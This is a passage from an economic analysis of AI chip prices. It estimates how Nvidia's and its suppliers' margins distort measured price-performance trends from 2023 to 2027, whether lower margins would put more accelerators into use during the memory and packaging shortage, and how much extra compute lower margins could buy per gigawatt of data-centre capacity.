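The distortion also shrinks over long periods, because a markup cannot keep growing quickly. A markup of four that grew by 20% a year would reach 25 after a decade, a gross margin of 96%. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, the rack version of the B300, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, a gain of about 49% a year over nine years. If Nvidia's markup had doubled over those nine years, performance per dollar of manufacturing cost would have grown by about 61% a year (own calculation, 2016 and 2025 inputs). The same doubling over two or three years would create a much larger gap between the two growth rates.

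### The measured trend

Epoch AI's estimate for 2023–2025 covers 24 accelerators. For each quarter, it divides the combined speed of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = sum of (speed × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Most chips do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so their speed by this measure is the same at either length. Spending is in constant 2025 dollars, and chips with higher sales count for more.

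Performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² in late 2025. An exponential fit to the 12 quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still uses the 49% figure.

The growth behind that figure was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year (own calculation). The confidence interval comes from resampling the quarterly figures, so it does not cover errors in the prices. Epoch AI also uses a single price for each chip except the H100, so it misses any later discounts on the others.

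The trend also depends on the number format used to compare chips. Epoch AI's prices and scores imply that a GB300 counts as nearly four H100s and a GB200 as 2.5. The GB300 scores higher because of its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, since its 8-bit speed is the same as the GB200's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which the leading AI labs widely use for training. Scoring the GB300 by its 8-bit speed and refitting the curve lowers the trend from 49% to about 40% a year (own calculation, 2023–2025 inputs).

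Average performance per dollar grew partly because the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, almost disappeared from the market after 2024. The H20 offered only a third of the H100's performance per dollar and made up about a tenth of spending in 2024. The average rose by 91% from 2024 to 2025, but by 83% without the H20 (own calculation).

### Correcting for Nvidia's reported margin

Nvidia's gross margin rose from 57% in fiscal 2023 to 75% in the quarter to January 2026. Its ratio of price to cost therefore rose from 2.3 to 4.0, or about 20% a year over three years. If the ratio rose at the same rate for accelerators, whose performance per dollar of price grew by 49% a year, their performance per dollar of manufacturing cost grew by 79% a year (1.49 × 1.20 = 1.79).

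That correction is too large. The 57% margin includes that year's charges for unsold stock, which did not make new chips more expensive to build. Nvidia also sold many more gaming cards relative to data-centre products in fiscal 2023. The table removes each effect in turn. The last row applies an assumed margin of 58.5% to everything outside the data-centre business in both periods. This is S&P Global's estimate of the gaming margin for mid-2026.

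| Margin used | Fiscal 2023 | Quarter to January 2026 | Growth in markup per year | Growth in performance per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 57% | 75% | 20% | 79% |
| Without the stock charges | 65% | 75% | 12% | 67% |
| Data-centre business only | 70% | 77% | 8% | 61% |

(Own calculation, fiscal 2023 and 2026 accounts.)

Even 8% may be too high, because it is measured from fiscal 2023, which covers most of calendar 2022, before Epoch AI's price series starts. By fiscal 2024, the company-wide margin had reached 72.7%. Measured from that year, the markup grew by only about 4% a year, which would raise the 49% trend to about 55% (own calculation).

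Nvidia's overall margin also depends on what it sells alongside its chips, so changes in those other sales can shift the margin when the markup on the chips is constant, or obscure a change in it. Comparing markups on successive accelerators avoids this problem but relies on less certain cost estimates.

### From the A100 to the H100

The A100 was Nvidia's main AI accelerator until late 2022. Epoch AI puts its price in 2022 and 2023 at $10,000–15,000, with a central value of about $12,200. The H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and was roughly three times as fast, so the price per unit of speed fell by only 21%.

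Manufacturing cost per unit of speed probably fell much more than price. An A100 has one die of about 800 square millimetres, which costs about $240 at $9,000 per 7-nanometre wafer and a 60% yield. Its 80 GB of memory would cost $800–1,200 at $10–15 per gigabyte. Adding a guessed $900 for packaging and other parts brings the total to about $2,100. Raymond James put the H100's cost at around $3,100, according to Tom's Hardware. On those figures, cost per unit of speed fell by 53%, while Nvidia's markup rose from about 5.8 to 9.7 times cost (own calculation, 2022–2024 inputs).

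The H100 gained most of its speed by moving to a finer manufacturing process with a die of about the same size. This greatly reduced the manufacturing cost per operation, and Nvidia kept most of the saving.

How much the markup rose depends heavily on the A100's price. If the A100 sold for $15,000, the markup rose by 36%, and if it sold for $10,000, the markup doubled. The A100 was near the end of its life by 2023, so it may have sold for less than when it was new. At launch in 2020, Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server had a list price of $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU including the rest of the server.

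### From the H100 to the B200

The B200 uses the same manufacturing process as the H100, with two large dies instead of one and 2.4 times the memory. In hardware terms, it is roughly two H100s, so there was little reason for the cost of each operation to fall.

The B200 is about 2.27 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. This ratio follows from a calculation by IFP, a US think tank, of how much B200 production Nvidia would lose by making H200s. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The earlier ratio of 2.53 is for the GB200, the version in racks, which Nvidia rates about 10% faster than the B200.

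Suppose the H100 and B200 both sell for $35,000, and that the H100 costs $3,100 to make and the B200 $6,400. From the H100 to the B200, price per unit of speed falls by 56%, but manufacturing cost per unit of speed falls by only 9%. The rest of the price decline comes from Nvidia's lower markup, as the sale price drops from 11.3 times the manufacturing cost to 5.5 times.

The H100's $35,000 price is the weakest of these inputs. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's partners charged $30,000–40,000 at the height of the 2023 shortage, but Nvidia received less. Jensen Huang said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Both numbers look rounded, and Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper revenue suggests an average closer to $30,000. The Financial Times reported prices of $20,000–23,000 in September 2024, after Nvidia had cut them.

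The H100's manufacturing cost is also uncertain. Raymond James estimates it at $3,100. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make, including about $1,000 for its extra memory, which implies about $2,500 for an H100. Comparing Raymond James's H100 estimate with Epoch AI's $6,400 estimate for the B200 mixes methods and makes the B200 look cheaper relative to the H100 than Epoch AI's figures alone would.

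| Assumptions | Price per unit | Manufacturing cost per unit | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $35,000 | −56% | −9% | −52% |
| H100 at $30,000 | −49% | −9% | −43% |
| H100 at $25,000 | −38% | −9% | −32% |
| Same, both costs from Raymond James ($3,100 and $6,000) | −38% | −15% | −28% |
| Same, both costs from Epoch AI ($2,500 and $6,400) | −38% | +13% | −45% |
| H100 at $25,000, using the B200's 4-bit speed | −69% | −55% | −32% |
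| H100 at $25,000, per gigabyte of memory | −42% | −14% | −32% |

(Own calculation, 2023–2025 inputs. The B200 sells for $35,000 in every row. Costs are $3,100 and $6,400, and a unit is one unit of 16-bit speed, unless the row gives something else.)

Switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't change the comparison, because both chips double their speed. The 4-bit row favours the B200 much more because the B200 doubles its speed again, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode and must stay at 8-bit. Buyers who can use 4-bit numbers without losing much quality get far cheaper computing from a B200. The number format doesn't affect the change in markup, since price and cost are divided by the same speed. With the H100 priced at $25,000, Nvidia's markup fell by a third, whether the chips are compared on speed or memory.

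Prices for complete systems follow a similar pattern. SemiAnalysis estimates, in data collected by Epoch AI, that an H100 server cost about $34,000 per GPU in 2023 and $23,700 for large cloud companies in 2025. A GB200 rack costs those companies about $44,000 per GPU. Its price per unit of speed is 49% below the 2023 server's, but only 27% below the 2025 server's (own calculation). The H100's speed didn't change, so most of its price cut came from a smaller markup rather than better technology.

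In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected the B200's price to be surprisingly low and joked that the B stood for "Benevolence". The price may have seemed low because H100 prices had been unusually high during the shortage.

### Did the markup really fall?

Total spending provides a check on the fall in markup. In Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about $120 billion on accelerators in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. The four largest US designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Dividing buyers' spending by component spending gives an average markup of 5.5 in 2024 and 3.8 in 2025, a fall of about 29% after adjusting for inflation.

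These ratios are imperfect because the component totals include parts for chips that had not yet been sold, and buyers' spending includes some Chinese accelerators whose components are not in the totals. Removing three-quarters of the growth in Nvidia's inventories from the component totals, roughly the share that Epoch AI attributes to GPUs, raises the markups to 6.5 and 4.5 but leaves the percentage fall almost unchanged (own calculation).

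Nvidia's accounts also show a fall in the markup, but a smaller one. Excluding the H20 charge, the company's gross margin fell from 75.0% in fiscal 2025 to about 73.2% in fiscal 2026, which implies a 7% fall in the markup. The estimated fall for the data-centre business alone is 9%. If the markup on accelerators had fallen from 8 to 5.5, and accelerators made up three-quarters of data-centre revenue, the division's margin would have fallen by about four percentage points, but it seems to have fallen by a little over two (own calculation, fiscal 2025 and 2026 accounts).

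The component-based estimates therefore probably exaggerate the fall. They also use the same Epoch AI prices and component costs as the H100-to-B200 comparison, so the two are not independent. A real fall of 10% to 30% from 2024 to 2025 would fit most of the evidence.

### Suppliers' margins hide some of the progress

If suppliers' margins grow, Nvidia's manufacturing cost rises even if accelerators take no more resources to make. Adding the suppliers to the identity gives:

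growth in price = growth in resource cost + growth in suppliers' markup + growth in Nvidia's markup

TSMC's markup rose by 14% from 2023 to 2025, but the memory makers' margins on HBM are not public. If, for illustration, the H100's suppliers had a combined gross margin of 50%, compared with an estimated 56% for the B200's, resource cost per unit of speed would have fallen by 20% from the H100 to the B200, while manufacturing cost per unit of speed fell by 9%. With Epoch AI's costs for both chips, manufacturing cost per unit of speed rose by 13%, but resource cost would have fallen by 1% (own calculation, 2023–2025 inputs with a guessed 2023 margin).

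Suppliers' growing margins hid some technical progress, but resource cost per unit of speed still fell much less than price when Blackwell replaced Hopper.

### What changes in 2026 and 2027

Nvidia's markup on its chips seems to have barely changed with Rubin's arrival in 2026. Epoch AI prices the GB300 at $38,000–49,000, with a middle value of about $43,000, or 5.5 times its manufacturing cost of roughly $7,800. Rubin's reported $55,000 price is 5.4 to 6.0 times its estimated cost. Because the markups are similar, price-performance should reflect the change in manufacturing cost fairly well for this generation, regardless of the two chips' speeds. However, the Rubin price comes from Morgan Stanley, which may not define the price of a GPU in the same way as Epoch AI.

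Prices are likely to be a misleading guide to cost again in 2027. In the table, the price of a Rubin GPU rises by Nvidia's reported 15%, and the price of its memory rises from $18.40 to $32 per gigabyte.

| One Rubin GPU | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $55,000 | $63,250 | +15% |
| Manufacturing cost | $9,700 | $14,400 | +48% |
| Nvidia's markup | 5.7 | 4.4 | −22% |

(Own calculation, 2026 inputs and forecasts for 2027. Costs are midpoints for packaging yields of 79–90%.)

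The chip is just as fast in 2027 as in 2026 and takes about the same silicon, electricity and labour to make, but its performance per dollar of price falls by 13%. Correcting only for Nvidia's smaller markup is even more misleading, because it makes the technology appear 48% more expensive. That apparent increase comes from the memory makers' larger markup. After correcting for both markups, the resource cost has hardly changed.

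Nvidia's own forecasts imply a smaller effect. In the earlier example based on those forecasts, prices rise by 15%, costs rise by about a quarter, and the markup falls by 8%. These figures cover all of Nvidia's products, some of which use far less HBM than a Rubin GPU.

There may also be a short period in which costs rise and prices do not. Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027, before the price rise takes effect. If its products and prices stayed the same, that would mean costs about 13% higher than in the previous quarter (own calculation), an increase that a price series would not show.

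The suppliers' markup could stay high for a while. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the memory shortage will last through 2027, and reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and their machines. If prices fall when the shortage ends, the fall will look like technical progress even if the chips have not improved.

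### A range for each period

The table combines the component estimates with evidence from Nvidia's accounts. A negative number in the last column means that the manufacturing cost per unit of chip speed fell.

| Period | Price per unit of speed | Nvidia's markup | Manufacturing cost per unit of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, 2022–23 | −21% | +30% to +100% | −40% to −60% |
| H100 to B200, 2023–25 | −38% | −10% to −45% | −30% to +10% |
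| GB300 to Rubin, 2026 | Depends on speed | −2% to +8% | Similar to price |
| Rubin, 2026 to 2027 | +15% | −8% to −22% | +25% to +48% |

(Own calculation, rounded. The H100-to-B200 row uses 16-bit speed and a $25,000 H100.)

Epoch AI's 2023–2025 series starts when Nvidia was still selling A100s alongside its first H100s. Weighted by spending, those chips sold for about eight times their manufacturing cost. The mix at the end of 2025, mostly GB300s and GB200s, sold for about 5.6 times its manufacturing cost, so the markup fell by about 12% a year. These figures imply that performance per dollar of manufacturing cost grew by about 30% a year, well below the 49% measured per dollar of sale price. An estimate based on Nvidia's accounts since fiscal 2024 instead puts growth per dollar of manufacturing cost at 55% a year (own calculation, 2023–2025 inputs).

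The lower end of this 30–55% range deserves more weight, because Epoch AI's trend covers only accelerator prices, while the accounts cover everything Nvidia sells. Prices therefore more likely overstated than understated the fall in manufacturing cost in 2023–2025. Adding 20% a year to correct for Nvidia's rising margin would probably move the estimate in the wrong direction.

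## Would lower margins put more chips into use?

Nvidia could charge a third as much for its products and still cover its costs. Whether buyers would then get more accelerators depends on why the margin is high. If it comes from market power, Nvidia is limiting output to keep its price up, and a lower price would mean selling more chips. If it is a scarcity rent, which arises when factories are already full, a lower price would only move money from Nvidia to its buyers.

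### The same price cut in two markets

In the hypothetical market used earlier to explain double marginalisation, buyers would want 44,000 accelerators if they were free, and 1,000 fewer for every $1,000 added to the price. Each accelerator costs $4,000 to make. The table compares a single seller with plenty of factories to an industry that can make only 10,000 accelerators. In both cases, a government then caps the price at $14,000.

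| | Single seller, spare capacity | Capacity of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the cap | $24,000 | $34,000 |
| Gross margin before the cap | 83% | 88% |
| Accelerators sold before the cap | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Accelerators sold after the cap | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Profit before the cap | $400 million | $300 million |
| Profit after the cap | $300 million | $100 million |

The single seller stops at 20,000 chips because to sell more, it would have to lower the price of every chip. The cap lowers that price anyway, and each extra chip still earns $10,000, so the seller supplies all 30,000 that buyers want. In the shortage, buyers want 30,000 at the lower price, but the factories still make only 10,000, so orders for the other 20,000 go unfilled. Buyers save $200 million.

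Some of that saving may not reach the people who use the chips. If the maker charges less than buyers would pay, a reseller can keep the difference, as seems to have happened with the H100 in 2023.

A seller can also have market power during a shortage. If one company owned all the factories in the right-hand column, it would still charge $34,000 and sell 10,000 chips, just as competing companies would. But it would later stop expanding at 20,000 chips at most, while competing companies would keep building until the price barely covered the cost of the chips and the factories.

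### Signs of a shortage in 2026

Nvidia has reported tight supply for at least two years. In November 2024, finance chief Colette Kress expected demand for Blackwell to exceed supply for several quarters, CRN reported. A year later, Nvidia said cloud GPUs were sold out. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the following year from 70% to about 75%, still below the 100% that customers' forecasts had implied in August.

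The $111 billion rise in Nvidia's supply commitments over the quarter to October also suggests a shortage. A company that was holding back quantity to protect its price would have little reason to order so many parts. But memory prices were rising, so the number of parts on order probably grew by less than the 40% increase in value. A company with market power might also place large orders to keep scarce capacity away from rivals.

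Memory makers report an even bigger shortfall. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of SK Hynix's October call, customers want more than twice as much HBM as the company can supply, and its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029. SK Hynix expects the large cloud companies to increase their investment by over 60% in 2027, but supply to limit growth in DRAM sales to about 25%. Its chief executive has predicted that 2027 will be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

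All these companies benefit when customers believe supply is short, because that encourages customers to commit early. Customers may also order more than they need if they expect to receive only part of their order. TSMC seems to take the risk of over-ordering seriously. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October call, the company has sent its own teams to check construction and power supplies at US data centres, and it reports that the cloud companies are well prepared.

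Micron's adjusted operating margin rose from 26.8% to 81.2% in a year, according to Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. The same three companies made HBM throughout that year, so a change in competition is unlikely to explain the rise.

Lower memory prices could even mean fewer accelerators. Memory makers can use the same wafers for ordinary DRAM, which was already more profitable than HBM in 2026, and a price cap on HBM alone would encourage them to switch. Every 1,000 wafers switched to ordinary DRAM would remove the memory for about 2,600 Rubin GPUs, assuming the illustrative wafer used earlier, which holds 760 gigabytes of HBM (own calculation).

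Designers can still raise accelerator output somewhat by using scarce memory more sparingly. SK Hynix told analysts that some customers were moving from stacks of twelve dies to stacks of eight so that they could build more accelerators. The same number of memory dies would then supply 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory if the dies stayed the same size (own calculation). SK Hynix expects larger dies to make up much of that reduction. The change also requires more base dies and more assembly work, so factories would need enough capacity for both.

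### Signs of Nvidia's market power

Scarcity alone cannot explain why Nvidia's margins are so much higher than AMD's. Both companies buy from TSMC and the same memory makers, so the shortage affects them both. If their accelerators were interchangeable, buyers who couldn't get Nvidia's would bid up the price of AMD's until equal performance cost the same. But the margin on a B200 is 82%, while the margin on AMD's accelerators is below its company-wide average of about 50%. AMD's costs may be higher for the same performance, but they would have to be much higher to explain the whole gap.

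Kerravala argues that Nvidia's advantage lies more in the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips than in the silicon. A customer that changes supplier has to adapt and retest its programs, which can take hundreds of engineering hours for a single model. During that time, the customer's new accelerators earn less than they could.

The spread of in-house chips also suggests that Nvidia has market power. Google's and Amazon's chips need the same kinds of wafers, packaging and memory as Nvidia's, so designing them does little to relieve the shortage, but it does avoid Nvidia's margin. It can also give a company its own place in TSMC's queue, which is useful even to a buyer that doesn't mind Nvidia's prices.

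Nvidia's past margins give a rough idea of how much of its profit comes from each source. It earned a 62% gross margin in fiscal 2020, before the AI shortage. At that margin, a B200 that costs $6,400 to build would sell for about $16,800 and earn $10,400 of gross profit, compared with $28,600 at a price of $35,000. The $18,200 difference is probably an upper limit on Nvidia's scarcity rent per chip, because Nvidia mostly sold gaming cards in 2020 and its position in AI has strengthened since (own calculation, 2025 inputs).

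Nvidia could cut its prices a lot without putting many more accelerators into use in 2026 or 2027, because memory and packaging limit how many it can make. Its market power affects who keeps the profit from the shortage. Lower prices would increase the quantity more later in the decade, once suppliers had time to expand capacity to meet the larger orders.

### How long new capacity takes

TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. It spent $13.8 billion of that in the third quarter, about 30% of its revenue for the quarter. Analysts expect it to invest $75 billion on average in 2027, though Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company had nearly 20 plants under construction.

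SK Hynix is spending at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion won in 2025 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Micron spent $13.8 billion in fiscal 2025 (Manufacturing Dive). It forecast spending of more than $25 billion in fiscal 2026 and an increase of over $10 billion in fiscal 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales*, 2026).

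Most of this money will not produce accelerators for some time.

| New capacity | Expected date |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X plant, HBM4 | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| TSMC Tainan, 3 nm | Mass production in the first half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, second plant | Mass production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first phase | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
| TSMC Tainan, additional 3 nm plant | Mass production in the first half of 2028 |
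| TSMC Japan, second plant, 3 nm | Mass production in 2028 |
| Kinsus, package substrates for Nvidia | Starts in late 2027, complete in the third quarter of 2028 |

The TSMC dates come from its October call, and the SK Hynix dates from Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Kinsus makes substrates, the layered boards beneath the chip package, and plans to increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Nvidia announced this expansion in November 2026. An accelerator needs all its parts, so new memory plants would add few accelerators if substrates ran short.

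More money would not speed up every part of chip production. TSMC says that chipmaking machines are in short supply. Samsung and SK Hynix both expect memory shortages to last for years despite higher investment, partly because manufacturing is becoming more complex (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). SK Hynix also told analysts that more plants would not necessarily increase supply, because HBM takes up a growing share of production and each move to a finer process adds less memory per wafer than it used to.

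### Would forced price cuts slow the expansion?

A company that starts a plant today may have only a few years of high prices left when the plant opens. As an example with invented figures, suppose a memory plant costs $20 billion and opens in two years. It earns $8 billion a year for the last two years of the shortage and $2 billion a year for the next six, a total of $28 billion. If a price cap halves the profit during the shortage, the total falls to $20 billion. The owner would then only recover its investment after ten years, with no profit to compensate for the risk, and would probably not build the plant.

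A price cap might discourage companies from building factories even if the government lifted it quickly, because they would expect another cap in the next shortage. This is the best argument against forcing down prices at TSMC and the memory makers, which own the factories.

It applies less directly to Nvidia, which owns no chip plants. If only Nvidia had to charge less, wafer and memory prices could stay the same, and making them could remain as profitable. But Nvidia's profits support new capacity by backing its commitments to buy from suppliers. At the October 2026 rate, Nvidia would need about five quarters of operating income to match its $390 billion of supply commitments. If it sold the same products at half the price, it would need about 20 quarters (own calculation). Commitments of that size would then be much riskier for Nvidia and for suppliers who build plants relying on them.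 Shilov puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

The usual reply is that much of the profit goes to shareholders instead of factories. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, about three times its operating expenses. Its board had added $150 billion to the share buyback programme in September, and $227.3 billion was still available at the end of the quarter, according to Nvidia's results.

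SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, including at least 30 trillion won in dividends and over 60 trillion won in buybacks (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix pledges to return $75 bil. to shareholders*). That is up to two and a half times what it spends on capacity. Ganglani notes that much of the money comes from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia, another memory company, but SK Hynix could have spent those gains on factories too.

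TSMC is different. In the third quarter it paid NT$156 billion in dividends and put almost three times as much into plants and equipment.

SK Hynix could afford lower prices. If it had sold everything at half price in the third quarter of 2026, with the same costs, it would still have made an operating profit of about 31 trillion won. Its capacity spending for the year averages about 10 trillion won a quarter (own calculation). But whether a new plant is worth building depends on what that plant will earn, regardless of how much the company has earned from its existing ones.

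The buybacks are therefore evidence against the claim that companies need today's margins to finance expansion, but lower expected margins could still lead companies to expand less. A buyer can address that problem by guaranteeing a minimum price for output from new plants, as some long-term memory contracts do.

### How the last two memory shortages ended

Memory makers have good reason to worry about what a plant will earn after a shortage, because prices have collapsed twice since 2018.

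| SK Hynix | Revenue (trillion won) | Operating profit (trillion won) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40.5 | 20.8 | 52% |
| 2019 | 27.0 | 2.7 | 10% |
| First quarter of 2022 | 12.2 | 2.9 | 24% |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 7.7 | −1.9 | About −25% |
| First quarter of 2023 | 5.1 | −3.4 | −67% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 104.6 | 83.3 | 80% |

The annual figures are from SK Hynix's 2018 results and SK hynix (2020). The quarterly figures are from SK hynix (2023), The Korea Times (2023), TelecomLead's *SK Hynix posts 58% drop in revenue to 5,088 bn won*, StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix* and SK hynix (2026). Two margins and the revenue for late 2022 are this report's own calculations.

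In 2018, data centres and smartphones were driving strong demand for memory. Memory makers had invested billions in new factories, Asia Times reports, and supply caught up just as demand slowed. The contract price of DRAM fell from over $8 in September 2018 to $2.80 in 2019, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Operating Profit Hits 7-Year Low, Rebound Expected This Year*. By the last quarter of 2019, SK Hynix's margin was 3%. Its operating costs had risen by 24% over the year while its revenue fell by a third (own calculation), so cheaper production did not cause the lower prices.

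Operating profit at Samsung's chip division also fell, from 44.6 trillion won to 14 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' Operating Profit Hits Lowest in 4 Years*. The division's margin fell from 52% to 22% (own calculation).

The next collapse was worse. A slowing world economy led customers to buy less when they already had too many chips. SK Hynix's margin fell from 24% to -67% within a year.

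Prices fell in both cases without a regulator or a new competitor forcing them down. But low margins did not mean more chips for long. SK Hynix cut output and investment in 2019, and memory makers cut production again in 2023. Plants take years to build, so putting off investment in those years probably made the 2026 shortage worse.

SK Hynix says this time is different, because its five-year agreements make demand and earnings more predictable. Investors seem less sure, and by late October 2026 SK Hynix's shares had fallen just over half from their mid-year peak, amid fears that AI spending would slow. On a Micron earnings call, a Barclays analyst asked whether all the new factories might lead to another oversupply.

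A memory glut would not necessarily make accelerators much cheaper. If HBM fell from $32 per gigabyte by 65%, as DRAM did in 2018–19, the cost of building a Rubin GPU would drop from about $14,400 to $7,300. If Nvidia kept its price at $63,250, its margin would rise from 77% to 88% (own calculation from forecast 2027 inputs). Buyers would pay less only if demand fell or if Nvidia had enough memory, packaging and substrates to make more accelerators than it could sell at that price. If demand fell, margins would be lower, but fewer chips would be in use.

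### Rivals, large buyers and competition authorities

Competition from other chip designers would put pressure on Nvidia's margin, but during a shortage it does little to increase total supply because the designers share the same suppliers. Competition among manufacturers helps more because a second source of packaging or wafers adds capacity. Nvidia is already working with the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL to expand advanced packaging outside TSMC. Intel and Samsung could likewise add capacity for logic dies if designers trusted their manufacturing processes.

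Large buyers can bargain for discounts, as OpenAI reportedly has. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing. This gives them bargaining power, but less than a year earlier, because sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled and the largest cloud companies' share fell from about 69% to 56% (own calculation). A threat to buy fewer chips also puts little pressure on Nvidia while other customers are waiting for them.

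A high price is not in itself illegal in the United States, but competition authorities can act against conduct that protects a high margin, such as punishing customers who buy from a rival. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) agreed to pay US fines of $300 million and $185 million for fixing DRAM prices. If the three HBM makers agreed to expand slowly, ending that agreement would eventually put more chips into use. But the memory slumps of 2019 and 2023 gave each company its own reason to be cautious, so slow expansion alone would be weak evidence of an agreement.

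Nvidia's supply agreements would be a harder case because they reserve capacity that AMD and others could use, but also give suppliers such as Kinsus a reason to build more. Kerravala reports that the agreements run to the end of the decade. If an authority banned them, rivals might get a larger share of today's capacity, but some of the capacity planned for 2028 might not be built.

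## How much extra compute could lower margins release in a takeoff?

The supply of packaging and memory limits how many accelerators Nvidia can sell in 2026 and 2027, whatever it charges for them. If every supplier could fill any order at the same cost per unit, a fixed budget would buy about twice as much compute with Nvidia selling at manufacturing cost, and nearly three times as much if Nvidia's suppliers gave up their margins too. These figures are upper bounds, and most buyers would get much less in the first years of a takeoff.

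### The formula

Let s be the share of a buyer's spending that goes on accelerators, and suppose their price falls by a factor F. Each dollar of spending used to buy s dollars' worth of accelerators and 1 − s dollars' worth of everything else, such as buildings, cooling and electricity. The same things now cost s/F + (1 − s) dollars, so the gain in compute is:

compute gain = 1 / (1 − s × (1 − 1/F))

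If accelerators take 60% of spending and removing a 75% margin cuts their price to a quarter, the same budget buys 1.8 times as much compute. If their price falls to a twelfth, roughly the ratio of a B200's resource cost to its price, the budget buys 2.2 times as much. The second price is two-thirds lower than the first but adds little compute, because the other 40% of the original spending is on things whose prices haven't changed. For the same reason, even free accelerators would raise compute only 2.5-fold.

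### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures AI data centres by the electrical power they draw, and the largest now draw gigawatts (billions of watts). In FactSet's transcript of the August call, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said Nvidia could earn about $18 billion per gigawatt from Hopper systems, $25 billion from Blackwell and $40 billion from Vera Rubin. Jensen Huang put the total cost of a gigawatt at $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier.

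For the Blackwell period, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. It also gives a cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Nvidia doesn't say which kind of gigawatt it means, but server power fits better. If it meant total site power, computing hardware would cost only about $20 billion per gigawatt, less than the $25 billion that Nvidia alone expects to earn.

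Purchase prices understate the hardware's share, because servers have to be replaced sooner than buildings. In its model of a one-gigawatt data centre, Epoch AI turns purchase prices into yearly costs by multiplying them by 0.24 for servers and networking and by 0.13 for buildings. These factors cover both replacement and a return on the money invested. Epoch AI's inputs also give the cost of electricity:

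1 million kW × 8,760 hours × 71% average use × 1.14 for overheads × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $0.6 billion a year

| Per gigawatt, in billions | Blackwell, to buy | Blackwell, per year | Vera Rubin, to buy | Vera Rubin, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's products | $25 | $6.0 | $40 | $9.6 |
| Other computing hardware | $5 | $1.2 | $5 | $1.2 |
| Buildings, power and cooling | $14 | $1.8 | $15 | $2.0 |
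| Electricity | – | $0.6 | – | $0.6 |
| Total | $44 | $9.6 | $60 | $13.3 |
| Nvidia's share | 57% | 62% | 67% | 72% |

(Own calculation, 2025 and August 2026 inputs, rounded. The split of Vera Rubin's other $20 billion is a guess based on Blackwell.)

The Blackwell total is slightly above the $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's full model, which also counts maintenance, staff and taxes but presumably starts from lower purchase prices. Expensive electricity would not change much. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon's estimate that electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour would cost $1.3 billion a year, which would lower Nvidia's share of a Vera Rubin site from 72% to 68%.

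The hardware's lifespan matters more. If servers lasted three years instead of five, Epoch AI's yearly total would rise from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion, and Nvidia's share of a Vera Rubin site would be about 77% (own calculation). A takeoff could shorten the servers' useful life if much better chips arrived every few months, although a severe shortage would keep old chips in use longer.

### The gain at current costs

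Nvidia's October 2026 margin of 74.8% corresponds to an F of about four for everything it sells. If Nvidia's suppliers also gave up their margins, F would be about nine, assuming the 56% combined margin estimated for the B200's suppliers applied to the whole system. This is lower than the 12 for a B200 alone because Nvidia earns lower margins on the other parts of a rack.

| Share of spending | Fall in price | Compute gain | Doublings | Months of growth |
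|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | To a quarter | 1.8 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 60% | To a twelfth | 2.2 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 72% (Vera Rubin) | To a quarter | 2.2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 72% | To a ninth | 2.8 | 1.5 | 13 |
| 72% | Free | 3.6 | 1.8 | 17 |

(Own calculation, 2025 and 2026 inputs.)

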